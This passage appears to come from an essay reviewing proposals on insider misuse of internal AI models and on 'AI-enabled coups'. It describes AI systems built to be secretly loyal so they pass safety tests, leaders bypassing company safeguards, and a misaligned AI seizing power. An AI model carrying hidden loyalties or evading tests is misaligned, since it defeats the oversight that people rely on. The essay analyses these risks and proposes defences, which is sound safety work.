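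| Motive | How the company vets people for sensitive roles, how often staff break security rules, and how it handles worrying behavior |
| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access, including to models with fewer safeguards, and how the company logs and limits their use |

The developer would update the report every three months, or within 14 days if something undermined its safety argument, such as a serious security incident.

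Evidence on opportunity seems the most useful, because an inspector can count the people with access and test whether the controls work. Evidence on motive is much weaker. Delaney and colleagues count a low number of flagged employees in the developer's favor, but a company that never looked would also have a low number. They acknowledge that even excellent vetting can't eliminate the risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They also cite a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said its security standard at the time wasn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

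Delaney and colleagues judge whether risk is acceptable by asking whether internal use adds meaningful risk beyond publicly available AI. That is a sensible way to isolate what the company is responsible for, but as public models become more dangerous, an internal model could also become more dangerous and still pass the test.

Delaney and colleagues would send the information about staff to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of who gets access, what the monitoring looks for and how the company vets people could help a malicious insider evade these controls. Companies rarely publish the results of security tests for the same reason.

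This is a good argument for hiding the details, but not for hiding everything. An employee on the security team already knows most of them, so secrecy protects better against other staff and outside recruiters than against the people with the most access. Secrecy also prevents customers and journalists from noticing that a company's controls are poor. A developer could safely publish how many people can use models without safeguards, how many accesses an independent auditor checked, and how many of those had no valid reason. Delaney and colleagues also recognize that a regulator would need enough expert staff to assess the rest.

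### When the misuser is in charge

All these controls weaken when the misuser runs the organization. Leaders can approve their own access, choose the second person, dismiss the auditor or declare that a change was authorized.

This has already happened on a small scale. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to logs collected by a website. The former girlfriend learned about the searches because he told her. She didn't feel safe asking his department for help. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" she said to The Washington Post. A judge denied her a restraining order for lack of evidence but suggested that she complain to the county sheriff. The sheriff's office passed the case to state investigators, who arrested the chief three months later. He died before trial.

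In Creve Coeur, Illinois, another chief allegedly told his officers to track his former wife. Requiring a second person's approval is a weak safeguard if that person works for the one seeking it. The Braselton case moved forward only after it reached an agency that the chief didn't command.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a far larger version of this problem, in which the leaders of an AI company, a government or an army use AI to seize control of a country. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all of their jobs would remove that check, and Davidson and colleagues identify three ways a leader might exploit its absence.

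A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. He could also have systems built that are secretly loyal to him, which would pass safety tests and serve him later. If AI did most of a company's research, its chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. Finally, he could keep the most capable models for himself and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

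Davidson and colleagues recommend security that holds even against senior executives, independent checks for secret loyalties, and rules that make AI systems refuse to help with a coup. They also want developers to share information and capabilities with several independent groups. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one company, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.

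The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try. They describe a plausible series of steps but give no evidence that anyone is planning this, and several people could stop an attempt by noticing it, refusing to help or using a rival company's AI to resist. They agree that the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead of the others, but think it is still serious with several leading projects.

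An AI-enabled coup could also backfire. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI so completely that a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader but not a reckless one.

The most practical objection is that the leader controls the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They reply that one person can't remove government oversight or limits that the technology itself enforces, and that removing a well-established safeguard would be harder to justify. Some leaders may also never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. These replies are reasonable, but a leader could also keep an audit in place and staff it with allies. Government oversight also gives more power to heads of state,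 whom Davidson and colleagues also list as a threat. Splitting the oversight between bodies that answer to different people, such as a court, a legislature and an outside auditor, would make it harder for one person to control.

Sharing capabilities also creates risks. *The coup that arrived early*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's Project Glasswing put capabilities of this kind in the hands of a small coalition, regardless of its members' intentions. Admitting many more people would make such a program less exclusive, but each additional user adds to the risk of ordinary misuse. A better compromise may be to let several outside bodies test the most capable models and inspect records of how the company's leaders use them, without giving thousands more people access.

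Developers could also keep fewer dangerous models. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's version of *AI-enabled coups* suggests training internal models that are useful without being helpful-only, and making versions without safeguards only for particular tests, then deleting them. Executives and other staff would then have fewer unrestricted models to misuse. The chief executive should also need a second person's approval to use one, and a copy of the approval record should go to someone the chief executive can't fire.
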